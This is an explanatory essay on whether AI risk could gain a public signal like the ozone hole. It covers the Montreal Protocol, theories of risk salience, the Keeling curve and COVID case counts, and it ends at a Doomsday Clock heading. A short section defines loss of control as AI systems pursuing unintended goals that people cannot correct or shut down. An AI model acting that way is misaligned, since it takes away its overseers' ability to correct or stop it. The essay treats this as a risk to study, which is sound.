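# Whether AI risk can have a visible signal like the ozone hole

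## The ozone hole and the treaty that followed

The ozone hole is a thinning of the ozone layer that appears over Antarctica each southern spring. British scientists reported it in 1985. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit the chemicals that later turned out to cause the hole, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

People who want governments to act on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history. In the podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, looks to the Montreal Protocol for lessons about uncontrollable AI. The history appeals to them because almost nobody could perceive ozone loss directly until measurements made it visible, and a treaty came soon after. The measurements served as a signal, meaning an observation that shows people a danger is present or growing. Whether AI risk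 could have a similar signal depends partly on what the ozone signal achieved, which the popular version of the story overstates.

### Ozone, CFCs and the "hole"

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere. Most of it lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that damages DNA. When the ozone layer thins, more of this light reaches the ground. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the risks.

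Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used from the 1930s onwards in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and many other products. They are non-toxic, don't burn, and are so stable that they don't break down in the lower atmosphere. Instead, they drift up to the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone, where stronger ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times.

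The process runs much faster over Antarctica. Clouds of frozen particles form in the extreme cold of polar winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones. When sunlight returns around September, ozone levels collapse for some weeks and then recover. Scientists measure the ozone above a point in Dobson units, where 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. By convention, the hole is the area where the reading falls below 220 units, though some ozone remains inside it. Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* uses the same definition. According to the US agency NOAA, the name described satellite images in which very low values encircled the continent, a picture that was easy to grasp at a glance.

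### From the first warning to the treaty

The warning about ozone came from theory, before anyone had observed a loss. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the effects of rocket emissions, worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a large source of that chlorine.

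Some governments acted anyway. American shoppers began buying fewer aerosol cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in most of them. Canada and several other countries introduced similar bans that year, according to a Macmillan textbook. The US Congress had also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that regulators could restrict, without first proving harm, any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. All of this happened at least seven years before the public heard of an ozone hole.

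International talks went more slowly. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) traces them from a UN plan of action in 1977 to a working group that started drafting a treaty in January 1982. The group could not agree on controls. On 22 March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework that committed them to cooperate and to develop measures later but did not require cuts in CFCs. Countries that favoured controls, including Canada, the United States and the Nordic states, also proposed a resolution calling for a follow-on protocol.

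Two months later, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported measurements from the British Antarctic Survey's station at Halley Bay. October ozone there had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the mid-1970s to below 200 in 1984. The circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, so they looked for a chemical cause and suggested chlorine. They also noted that the standard models, built for a latitude of 30° north, predicted only small changes for at least another decade.

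The discovery nearly didn't happen. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Richard Benedick (2005) says that the British group hesitated to publish because the numbers looked too fantastic, and that programmers had set the computers for US and Japanese satellites to reject readings that low as errors. Once scientists knew what to look for, satellite data confirmed the loss across a wide region. NOAA also gives evidence against the claim that the hole was older than the CFC problem. That claim was based on readings of just 110–120 units at a French station in the spring of 1958, but better instruments at other Antarctic stations showed nothing similar that year.

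Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about two, before ozone showed any effect and then collapsed. Halley's ozone series was an indicator, a signal measured repeatedly on one scale to track change. It stayed nearly flat for decades while chlorine built up, which matters for anyone hoping to find an early signal of some other danger.

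Governments began formal negotiations in December 1986 and adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole came afterwards. An expedition was taking measurements over Antarctica during the final days of negotiations, and its first results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs and related gases had caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, and that ozone had also thinned slightly over North America, Europe, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986.

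In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the halving with a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Over the years they expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

The recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The hole's size varies from year to year, so a single year can suggest more or less recovery than has occurred. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, though it would have been larger without the treaty. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds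 that isolates cold air over the pole.

### How many governments signed

According to the Center for Humane Technology's summary of its episode, all 198 UN member nations met in Montreal to sign the treaty. A correction on the page changes the spoken figure of 190 to 198. The summary's claim is a common mistake that is easy to check against the treaty records.

The Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* lists every signature by date. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987, and Greece and the Soviet Union followed before the end of the year. The total had reached 46 when the signing period closed a year after the conference, the figure also given in the United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*. China and India did not sign, but China joined in 1991 and India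 in 1992, after the London meeting had created the fund.

The treaty now has 198 parties, including the European Union and a few others that are not UN members. It first became universal on 16 September 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified it as the 196th party. UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) announced the ratification the same day. Going from two dozen states to all of them took 22 years. This is useful to know for anyone using Montreal as a model, because it means a fairly small group can start.

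### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Many accounts assume that the discovery of the ozone hole led to the treaty. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, writes in *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that the finding "led to the total ban of CFCs". IISD, a Canadian policy institute, similarly writes in *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* that world leaders coordinated once people learned of the hole.

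Benedick, the chief US negotiator, remembers it differently. He testified that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, which did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and the available UV-B readings had gone down. On his account, governments accepted real costs to prevent a harm they could not yet demonstrate. The treaty's wording is consistent with this. The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), refers to emissions that are "likely to result in adverse effects".

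The political scientist Karen Litfin disputed this in her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*. Parson's review (1997, *International Environmental Negotiations*) sets out her argument. The science of the time allowed several readings, which suited different interests. Some stressed how little ozone loss the models predicted at current emissions, while others stressed what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades, an emphasis that became prominent in 1986. Litfin accepts that negotiators claimed to be leaving the hole out of their deliberations, but argues that it still changed which readings a government could respectably defend. Because ozone was visibly collapsing over one part of the planet, it became harder to defend the reading that stressed small predicted losses.

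Some still preferred to wait after the discovery, though. Britain's government strongly opposed meaningful controls in 1985 and, according to Benedick, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole. An association of American chemical companies paid for the work instead.

The hole cannot explain the aerosol bans, the Vienna Convention or the push for a protocol, because all of them came before the paper. It might explain why negotiations then sped up. Three years of drafting before Vienna had produced no controls, while nine months of negotiation before Montreal produced an agreement to cut CFCs by half. But other things changed in that interval too. About 150 scientists completed a huge joint assessment of the stratosphere, the growth projections gained attention, and in September 1986 the main American industry coalition accepted international limits. We cannot observe how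 the 1987 negotiations would have gone without the hole, and Parson notes that Litfin herself acknowledged that her method could not test rival explanations. Benedick was defending his own achievement in his testimony, and Parson warns that studies by participants tend to carry the participants' biases.

Litfin's version, in a modest form, seems the more plausible of the two. Negotiators can sincerely keep a finding out of the formal argument and still work in a political climate that the finding has changed. Parson also summarises a chapter by Szell, who found that activists used periods of high political concern to push through strong measures, which stayed in place when concern faded. Even a short period of alarm can therefore have lasting results.

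The case that the signal influenced governments is stronger after 1987, once scientists had achieved attribution, which means publicly linking a harm to its cause. Governments agreed to a full phase-out within about two years of the 1988 report. But the hole was only part of the news, since the same report showed ozone losses over the places where most of those governments' citizens lived. Litfin observed that the parties to these later talks used chlorine in the stratosphere as a proxy, something people measure in place of the harm itself. They judged each proposal by its effect on chlorine because scientists agreed more about chlorine than about the ozone loss that would follow.

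### Was ozone an unusually easy problem?

The industry was small and found substitutes, which is another reason to be cautious about how much the hole contributed to the treaty. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so producers that wanted export markets had a strong reason to want their governments to join. Falkner (2005) counts business interests that favoured regulation among the key ingredients of effective environmental agreements, and large CFC producers were well placed to sell the replacements.

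A reader commenting on Tom Dlal's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that the Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to problems like AI. The reader argued that ozone depletion was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because few plants made the chemicals responsible and those chemicals were easy to replace.

This is partly hindsight. European and Japanese opponents insisted at the time that alternatives were unworkable or too expensive, and Benedick says that the treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology. The substitutes came quickly because the treaty guaranteed a market for them. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC alternatives, and AT&T soon announced a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit. The small number of producers, however, was an advantage that existed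 before the treaty.

Another commenter replied that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading companies in one country, so a temporary pause would be fairly easy to impose. That leaves out the Chinese developers. I think the bigger difference, which the commenter didn't address, is that a refrigerator maker could swap one coolant for another and sell the same refrigerator. It is unclear what the equivalent swap would be for a company that sells the AI capability itself. So even if the ozone hole did speed up the treaty, the treaty regulated an industry that could comply at low cost, and an equally strong signal might achieve less elsewhere.

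### The danger on the AI side

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will cause or enable harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Researchers mostly worry about two routes to such harm. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people cannot correct them or shut them down. The second is large-scale misuse, in which someone uses AI to do something like build a biological weapon or disable a country's power grid.

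An AI model is the trained program that produces answers. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or command line, and let it take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Agents matter for both routes because they act in the world as well as produce text.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to build one, and they do not fully know in advance what it will be able to do. They find out largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. The developer usually runs some before release, and independent organisations and government institutes run others.

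## What makes a danger salient

Most people who aren't specialists never hear about the results of AI evaluations. Whether a danger reaches voters and politicians depends on its salience, meaning how easily it comes to mind and how important it seems compared with other issues. Scientists warned about both ozone depletion and climate change, but ozone depletion became salient in the 1980s in a way that climate change did not. The explanations several researchers have proposed for this difference suggest what to look for in a signal of AI risk.

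### Worry and priority

Surveys can measure public feeling about a danger in two ways, which may give very different results. Prompted concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a named danger. Unprompted importance is the share of people who name an issue themselves when asked what matters most.

Prompted concern about a danger can be much higher than its unprompted importance. In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 people to name the most important problem facing their country. Five people (0.5%) say asteroids, and the rest name other problems, such as the cost of living, health care and immigration. The pollster then asks the same people how worried they are that a large asteroid will hit the Earth, and 700 (70%) say they are somewhat or very worried.

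The people in this example understand both questions and answer them honestly. They can worry about any number of dangers when a pollster lists them, but the open question allows only one answer, so someone worried about both asteroids and rent has to choose. A politician who saw only the 70% might expect voters to reward spending on telescopes, but they probably wouldn't.

Now suppose an asteroid narrowly misses a city and the pollster repeats both questions. Prompted concern rises only slightly, to 75%, because most people were already worried. Unprompted importance rises to 12%, which is 24 times its earlier level. When most people already say they fear something, a new signal will mostly show up in unprompted importance.

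### Why some dangers come to mind more easily

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic and tested it in experiments with 877 participants. One experiment asked whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All the letters in the test are more common in the third position, but most people chose the first because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter.

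Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others, in which people thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease and that murder was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder. An obvious explanation is that people hear much more about murders.

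People cannot recall examples of a danger that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgement under uncertainty*, noted that people also judge how plausible a development is by how easily scenarios come to mind. A disaster therefore seems more likely to someone who can easily imagine the steps leading to it. A film can supply those steps even if they are unrealistic.

Ease of recall doesn't fully explain why people fear some hazards more than others that kill just as many. The psychologist Paul Slovic addressed this in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in the journal *Science*. It drew on studies in which members of the public rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people could control their exposure. Most of the variation fell along two dimensions:

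- Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, or when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.
- Unknown risk is high when people can't observe the hazard, when it is new, when science understands it poorly, or when the harm comes long after the exposure.

The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed expected deaths. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic also argued that the reaction to an accident depends on what people infer from it. A train crash can kill many people and change little, because people understand trains. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident killed nobody, yet it imposed huge costs on the whole industry because people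 took it as evidence about reactors in general.

Ozone loss fits both dimensions well because it involved cancer, invisible rays and a delay of years between exposure and illness. But climate change is also invisible, delayed and potentially catastrophic, so these two dimensions alone can't explain why the public responded sooner to ozone loss.

### Ungar's comparison of ozone and climate change

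The sociologist Sheldon Ungar worked on that puzzle for more than a decade. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), he observed that scientists' warnings about climate change got little public attention until the drought of summer 1988. The drought scared people, and they listened to the warnings until the scare passed. Ungar concluded that environmental claims do best when they are linked to a dramatic event, and suggested that such scares might also matter for future problems involving new techniques.

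In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), Ungar asked why the ozone hole had led to more public understanding and concern than climate change. He assumed that most people know little science. As specialised knowledge grows, so does the amount that any one person doesn't know, and people have few reasons to catch up. A technical danger therefore needs help to reach the public. Ungar thought the ozone hole had two advantages.

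The first was a bridging metaphor, Ungar's term for a familiar image from popular culture that makes a technical danger easy to grasp. *Ozone Hole Again in the News but Minus the Alarmism*, a New American article hostile to climate campaigners, quotes his explanation at length. Anyone who has watched *Star Trek* or *Star Wars* can picture lethal rays coming through a damaged shield, and people know without training that a shield shouldn't have a hole in it. The greenhouse effect sounds harmless by comparison, and life on Earth does depend on it. A forecast of two or three degrees of warming also sounds harmless, since the temperature often changes by more than that in a day.

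Ozone also had the advantage of becoming what Ungar called a "hot crisis", a risk that felt immediate and concrete and had some relevance to everyday life. People could talk about sunburn and change their deodorant. Ungar later added that surprising events kept giving people new reasons to discuss ozone.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from comparing the histories of ozone depletion and climate change, which differed in many ways besides their metaphors. CFCs had few producers and many substitutes, while most of the economy ran on fossil fuels. It is also easy to credit a metaphor once you know which problem drew public attention. If the public had ignored ozone depletion, someone could have explained that a hole over Antarctica sounded remote and that nobody had ever seen the ozone shield.

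American shoppers started to abandon spray cans in the mid-1970s, before *Star Wars* came out and about a decade before anyone reported a hole. The idea of a hole therefore could not have influenced them, though the idea of a shield might have.

Experiments on metaphors give Ungar only modest support. Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog tested texts about the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints and greenwashing on 510 people in *The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts*. Some metaphors slightly increased how well people felt they understood. The University of Florida's *How to Talk About Climate Change Science* (2016) summarises an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues with over 1,000 participants, in which pie charts and simple statements about the scientific consensus worked better than longer metaphors. Neither experiment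 reproduces years of exposure to a phrase like "ozone hole", so they don't refute Ungar, but they suggest that adding a metaphor to a text won't achieve much by itself.

Ungar also claimed that the metaphor encouraged people to learn about ozone. Many of them seem to have learned little beyond the image, which suggests that a metaphor can make a danger well known without helping people understand it. Meira Cartea's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (2016) reports that eight out of ten Spaniards wrongly think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change. According to the University of Graz's *Fake facts*, 60% of Austrians surveyed called the hole the main cause of the greenhouse effect, and participants were on average about 81% certain of their answers to that question.

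### Solomon's three conditions

Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, led a 1986 expedition to Antarctica that helped identify the chemistry behind the ozone hole. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), she listed three conditions for society to deal well with an environmental problem. The problem has to feel personal, and a threat to one's grandchildren isn't personal enough. It has to be perceptible, so that people can see it or at least understand it. And people have to believe that practical solutions exist.

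Smog easily met the first two conditions, since people could see it and it made them ill. Times Higher Education's *Susan Solomon* retells a story from Solomon's book *Solvable* about Marge Levee, whose daughter had a severe asthma attack in 1957. Levee organized other Los Angeles mothers into a group called Stamp Out Smog. Lead in petrol was harder to perceive, because nobody can see it in a child's blood. Solomon credits measurements of children's blood lead levels with convincing people to get rid of it. Those measurements are an interesting model for other invisible dangers, since parents could learn from them how much lead was in their own child's blood.

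Solomon's list has a weakness similar to Ungar's. She drew it from successes, so it can't show whether other problems met the same conditions and still went unsolved. Climate change may become such a case. In Moms Clean Air Force's *Climate Questionnaire*, Solomon says it now meets all three conditions, though she also thinks the world has made a lot of progress on it.

Solomon's own history of ozone suggests that the conditions aren't all necessary, either. She told the Center for Humane Technology that the forecast in 1974 was for an ozone loss of about 5% over a hundred years. Nobody had perceived any damage, but American sales of spray cans still plummeted. The threat was personal because it involved cancer, and people could respond by switching to roll-on deodorant. Solomon doubts that governments would have acted on ozone without that change in shopping habits.

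A later example had almost no public involvement. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. The US Senate ratified the agreement in 2022 with the required two-thirds majority. Solomon says most people didn't know about it and there was almost no popular demand for it. Environmental groups and the industry both wanted it, and they had a working treaty to build on. Salience can therefore help start a policy without being needed at every later step.

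### Six tests for a signal

These accounts, together with the history of the ozone treaty, suggest six things to check about any proposed signal:

- Measurement: it is an indicator, so scientists can follow it over time.
- Picture: people without training can see or imagine what is wrong.
- Attribution: scientists and the public can link it to the right cause.
- Personal threat: people expect the harm to reach them, and not only strangers or later generations.
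- Timing: it appears while action can still prevent most of the harm.
- Remedy: it points to something people can do about the cause at a price they would accept.

Solomon's term "perceptible" covers both measurements and pictures of a danger, which are worth separating because a danger can have one without the other. Availability and Ungar's metaphors both concern the picture, while dread and the "hot crisis" mostly concern the personal threat. Attribution and timing affect whether salience helps more than they affect salience itself, since a vivid signal can direct people to the wrong cause or arrive too late.

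The ozone hole did well on some of these tests and poorly on others, so a signal of AI risk wouldn't need to pass all six to match it.

#### Measurement

Ground stations and satellites measured ozone well and in the same unit, so anyone could compare one October with another. The drop was also so large that, as Solomon told Drollette, "you didn't have to be a statistician" to see it. The slow loss that scientists forecast in 1974 would have been far harder to separate from natural variation, and might never have become front-page news.

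#### Picture

The encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* traces the first dramatic depiction of the hole to an animated video that used years of NASA satellite data. People had to design that picture from satellite measurements of ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Computers converted the measurements into ozone levels, and mapmakers chose a colour for each level. NASA's current maps use blue and purple for the lowest levels and yellow and red for the highest.

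The maps were right about the main point, that the ozone loss was real and very large. But the same data in different colours could have shown a much softer edge. The ozone picture required a series of design choices as well as a good measurement, but people who hope for an equivalent picture of AI risk sometimes talk as if someone only had to discover it.

#### Attribution

The ozone hole alone did not show what had caused it. It appeared over Antarctica, where hardly anyone used a spray can, and proof that CFCs were responsible came only after the treaty. The 1974 warning about CFCs helped because it had given scientists an explanation to test. Pongiglione (2012), in *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue*, argues that people need to understand causes to change their behaviour, and uses ozone as a supporting case. The surveys from Spain and Austria make it doubtful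 that the public understood the causes very deeply. Knowing that certain spray cans were bad for the ozone layer may have been enough for people to change their behaviour.

Public concern about the ozone layer was useful only once it had the right target. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), an article sceptical of the ozone "crisis", some scientists claimed in the late 1960s that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners would erode the ozone layer. Activists opposed the aircraft and Congress eventually ended the programme, but scientists later found that the airliners posed no great danger to ozone.

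#### Personal threat

The ozone hole's weakest point as a signal was its location over the emptiest continent on Earth. Solomon told the Center for Humane Technology that while working there she began to wonder whether people were "really going to care". In an editorial called *Wolf!*, Brooks complained that the public seemed to discount the hole. Some people asked why they should worry about Antarctica when Los Angeles had too much ozone, confusing the ozone in smog with the ozone layer. Others pointed out that even under pessimistic forecasts, ultraviolet light at high latitudes would only rise to the level already found near the equator.

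That last objection was better informed, but light that is normal at the equator can still be dangerous for pale-skinned people in Norway or Canada, and for crops that grow there.

The ozone hole became a personal threat only after forecasts and further measurements connected it to places where people lived. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected 40 million extra cases of skin cancer and 800,000 deaths in the United States over the following 88 years. President Reagan had skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985 and again in 1987. Solomon then joined a campaign in Greenland, and over the next couple of years scientists saw the same kind of chemistry in the Arctic, a region with "trees" and "people", as she put it. Measurements reported in 1988 also showed ozone losses at mid-latitudes.

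#### Timing

The signal came too late to prevent the ozone hole over Antarctica, but in time to prevent a global one. By the time scientists reported the loss, half of Antarctica's springtime ozone had gone, and the hole still opens every year. Solomon told Drollette that if emissions had continued on their path, there would have been an ozone hole over the whole planet by about 2050.

The world was lucky that the ozone-destroying chemistry ran fastest over Antarctica, where there were very few people to harm, because the damage there gave everywhere else an early warning. A danger without such a place might produce its first clear signal where people live. Solomon also stressed to the Center for Humane Technology that a mistake we can quickly undo is very different from one that lasts. We need earlier signals for harms that are harder to reverse.

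#### Remedy

The ozone problem did very well by this standard, partly because of how people used CFCs. Solomon says 75% of them went into spray cans. Shoppers could easily give those up, and an American campaign told them to "get on the stick", meaning stick deodorant. Refrigerators and air conditioners took longer. Manufacturers didn't have replacements ready to sell, but she says that having other options at least let them consider changing, and even at their peak CFCs were only 2% of the business of DuPont, a leading producer.

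Solomon expects this to be the hard part for AI. She said she is no expert on AI, but that AI companies are thinking about the enormous amounts of money they could make, so it would take more public pressure to move them. She also thought AI was too new for people to have anything to compare it to.

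## Signals for other global risks, from the Keeling curve to COVID case counts

The public follows several other global dangers through a single number each, and three of the best known measure different things. The Keeling curve measures a cause of harm, the carbon dioxide (CO2) that warms the climate. COVID case counts measured harm as it spread. The Doomsday Clock shows how close a group of experts thinks humanity is to catastrophe. The ozone readings from Halley Bay fell between cause and harm, since a thinner ozone layer is already damage, but the skin cancers it causes come later.

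### The Keeling curve

In the early twentieth century, some scientists suspected that burning fossil fuels was adding CO2 to the air, but they had few measurements, and those varied widely. *The History of the Keeling Curve* (Monroe) describes how Charles David Keeling, then a young researcher, overcame this problem in the 1950s by sampling air day and night in forests and mountains. CO2 rose at night, when plants and soils released it into a shallow layer of air, but it returned to about 310 parts per million (ppm) every afternoon, wherever he sampled. By then turbulence had mixed the local air with air from much of the hemisphere, so the afternoon readings represented a much larger area than the sampling site.

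Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano in the middle of the Pacific, has that kind of well-mixed air at 3,400 metres. Keeling's programme installed an infrared gas analyser there, which measures the CO2 in an air sample by how much infrared light the sample absorbs. The first reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 ppm. NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026) explains that scientists average the readings for each hour, keep only the hours when the air represents background conditions, and average those into days and months.

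The early results surprised Keeling. CO2 climbed until May, fell until October and then climbed again, because northern plants take up the gas as they grow in summer and return it in winter. The yearly average was also rising.

Atmospheric CO₂ has kept rising. The average for October 2026, near the bottom of the yearly cycle, was 426.69 ppm, according to EcoPortal's *La NOAA registra un récord en el ritmo de crecimiento del CO₂* (2026), which cites NOAA. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* reports two independent measurements of the May 2026 peak. The university's Scripps Institution of Oceanography measured 432.00 ppm, and NOAA, which has kept its own record at the observatory since 1974, measured 432.3 ppm, a difference of less than 0.1%.

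#### Why the curve hasn't produced another Montreal

The Keeling curve is about as good a measurement as one could ask for, but the climate treaties have achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, which lets each country choose its own target. Meanwhile, the average global rise in carbon dioxide sped up from 1.5 ppm a year in the 1990s to 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025, according to NOAA figures in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). At Mauna Loa, the rise averaged 2.61 ppm a year in the first half of the 2020s. The most ambitious scenarios of the UN's climate science panel require a rise of 1.33 to 1.79 ppm a year, according to the Met Office's *Atmospheric carbon dioxide rise to remain too fast to track global climate*.

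Neither attribution nor timing explains the difference. Monroe notes that the rise in CO2 has tracked fossil fuel burning remarkably closely, and no one could say the same of CFCs and the ozone hole when the Montreal talks ended. By the early 1970s, more than a decade before the ozone hole paper, the Keeling curve was getting serious attention and helping to launch research into the effect of CO2 on climate.

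The curve does worse on the other tests. The line clearly goes up, but it has no break in it, and 430 ppm means nothing to someone who doesn't know that the level was 270 to 280 ppm before the Industrial Revolution. The threat isn't very personal, because nobody falls ill from breathing this much CO2. The harm comes through heatwaves, floods and rising seas, and a person caught in a flood can't tell how much CO2 contributed to it.

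The biggest difference between ozone depletion and climate change is probably the remedy. Shoppers who worried about the ozone layer could switch to stick deodorant, but no similar product replaces the coal, oil and gas that supply most of the world's energy. A more precise graph wouldn't make these fuels cheaper to replace or settle which countries should pay.

The curve would also be slow to show that emissions cuts were working. If governments cut global CO2 emissions by a tenth, the concentration would still rise, at perhaps 2.25 ppm a year instead of 2.5, because roughly half of the CO2 from burning fuel stays in the air. EcoPortal gives the yearly increases at Mauna Loa as 1.84 ppm in 2022, 3.32 in 2023, 3.33 in 2024 and 2.23 in 2025. Those swings come largely from natural variation, such as the Pacific warming pattern El Niño. They are several times larger than the effect of the cut,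 so voters who had paid for it would see little change in the graph.

Still, the Keeling curve was valuable because it settled whether CO2 was rising. Governments could hardly have negotiated about emissions while that was in doubt. A measurement like this can settle a dispute about facts without resolving the one about costs.

#### Keeping a measurement going

The Keeling curve remains vulnerable despite its fame. Monroe reports that congressional budget cuts shut down the Scripps programme for a period in 1964, and that its funders later set bizarre conditions, including a quota of two new discoveries a year. Scientific American reports that a US budget proposal for the 2027 fiscal year would cut funding for the Mauna Loa observatory. Lava also interrupted the record in November 2022, when it buried more than a mile of the access road, and scientists took readings on the neighbouring volcano,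 Maunakea, until the following July.

Monroe argues for having two programmes because scientists get only one chance to measure each data point. Anyone who wants an equivalent record for a new danger has to start before most people care about it, and find someone to fund the work through the uneventful years.

### COVID case counts

In January 2020 researchers at Johns Hopkins University put a map online that marked reported cases of the new coronavirus with red circles. Within weeks news programmes were leading with the daily totals. The counts were personal in a way that CO2 readings are not, because a rise in someone's own town meant they were more likely to catch the virus that week. Cases were also easy to attribute to the virus, since a case usually meant a person who had tested positive.

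COVID case counts were a much worse measurement than Keeling's. Reported cases equal infections multiplied by the share that tests detect, and that share kept changing. If 10,000 people in a city catch the virus in one month and tests detect one in ten of them, the city reports 1,000 cases. If 8,000 people catch it the next month, but new test centres help detect one in four, reported cases double to 2,000 even though infections have fallen by a fifth.

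Reported COVID cases fell far short of actual infections. In June 2020 Robert Redfield, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated from antibody tests that there had been ten other infections for every case reported. President Trump, who complained that testing made the country look bad, told a rally that month that he had asked officials to "slow the testing down, please". Less testing would have lowered the case count without reducing infections. Deaths were harder to miss, but many countries undercounted them too. The World Health Organization later estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, while countries had reported 5.4 million COVID deaths.

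Statisticians knew better ways to track infections than the raw case count. Britain's Office for National Statistics tested randomly chosen households, so its estimates didn't depend on who sought a test. Other scientists measured traces of the virus in sewage. These methods took longer to set up, and by then the raw count was already the number most people knew.

#### How the counts changed behaviour

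Many people changed their behavior before governments told them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to track visits to American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by 60%, and they attributed only 7 percentage points of that drop to legal restrictions. Fear of infection seemed to explain much more, and visits fell further in counties that had reported more COVID deaths.

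Some governments wrote case counts into law. In April 2021 Germany introduced an "emergency brake" for districts that stayed above 100 new cases per 100,000 residents over seven days. Those districts had to impose night curfews, and above 165 their schools had to stop teaching in person. With a clear threshold, people knew what to expect and local politicians could not easily get around the rule. But a district could also trigger a curfew partly by testing more people.

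COVID case counts came out daily but lagged behind infections, because people took several days to develop symptoms and then had to get a test and wait for the result. If infections double every three days and a case takes nine days to appear in the figures, new infections are eight times higher by then. A government that waits for an alarming count therefore responds when the epidemic is already much larger than the count indicates.

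On the other hand, people could see that staying at home worked, because cases fell within weeks. No CO2 graph can show results that quickly. But staying at home meant giving up a great deal, and most people would do it only for a while.

#### How attention faded

England ended free testing for most people in April 2022, and Johns Hopkins stopped updating its COVID map in March 2023. COVID still caused or contributed to about 245,000 deaths in the United States in 2022, several times the toll of a bad flu season. Only about 17% of Americans got the updated booster released that autumn.

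Some of this loss of interest was reasonable. Vaccines and earlier infections had made the average infection far less deadly, so 10,000 cases in 2022 meant much less harm than 10,000 cases in 2020. But a signal that relies on the public for its data can also fall faster than the danger does. As people became less worried, they took fewer tests, or tested at home and didn't report the results, which lowered the counts and gave everyone else less reason to worry.

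### The Doomsday Clock

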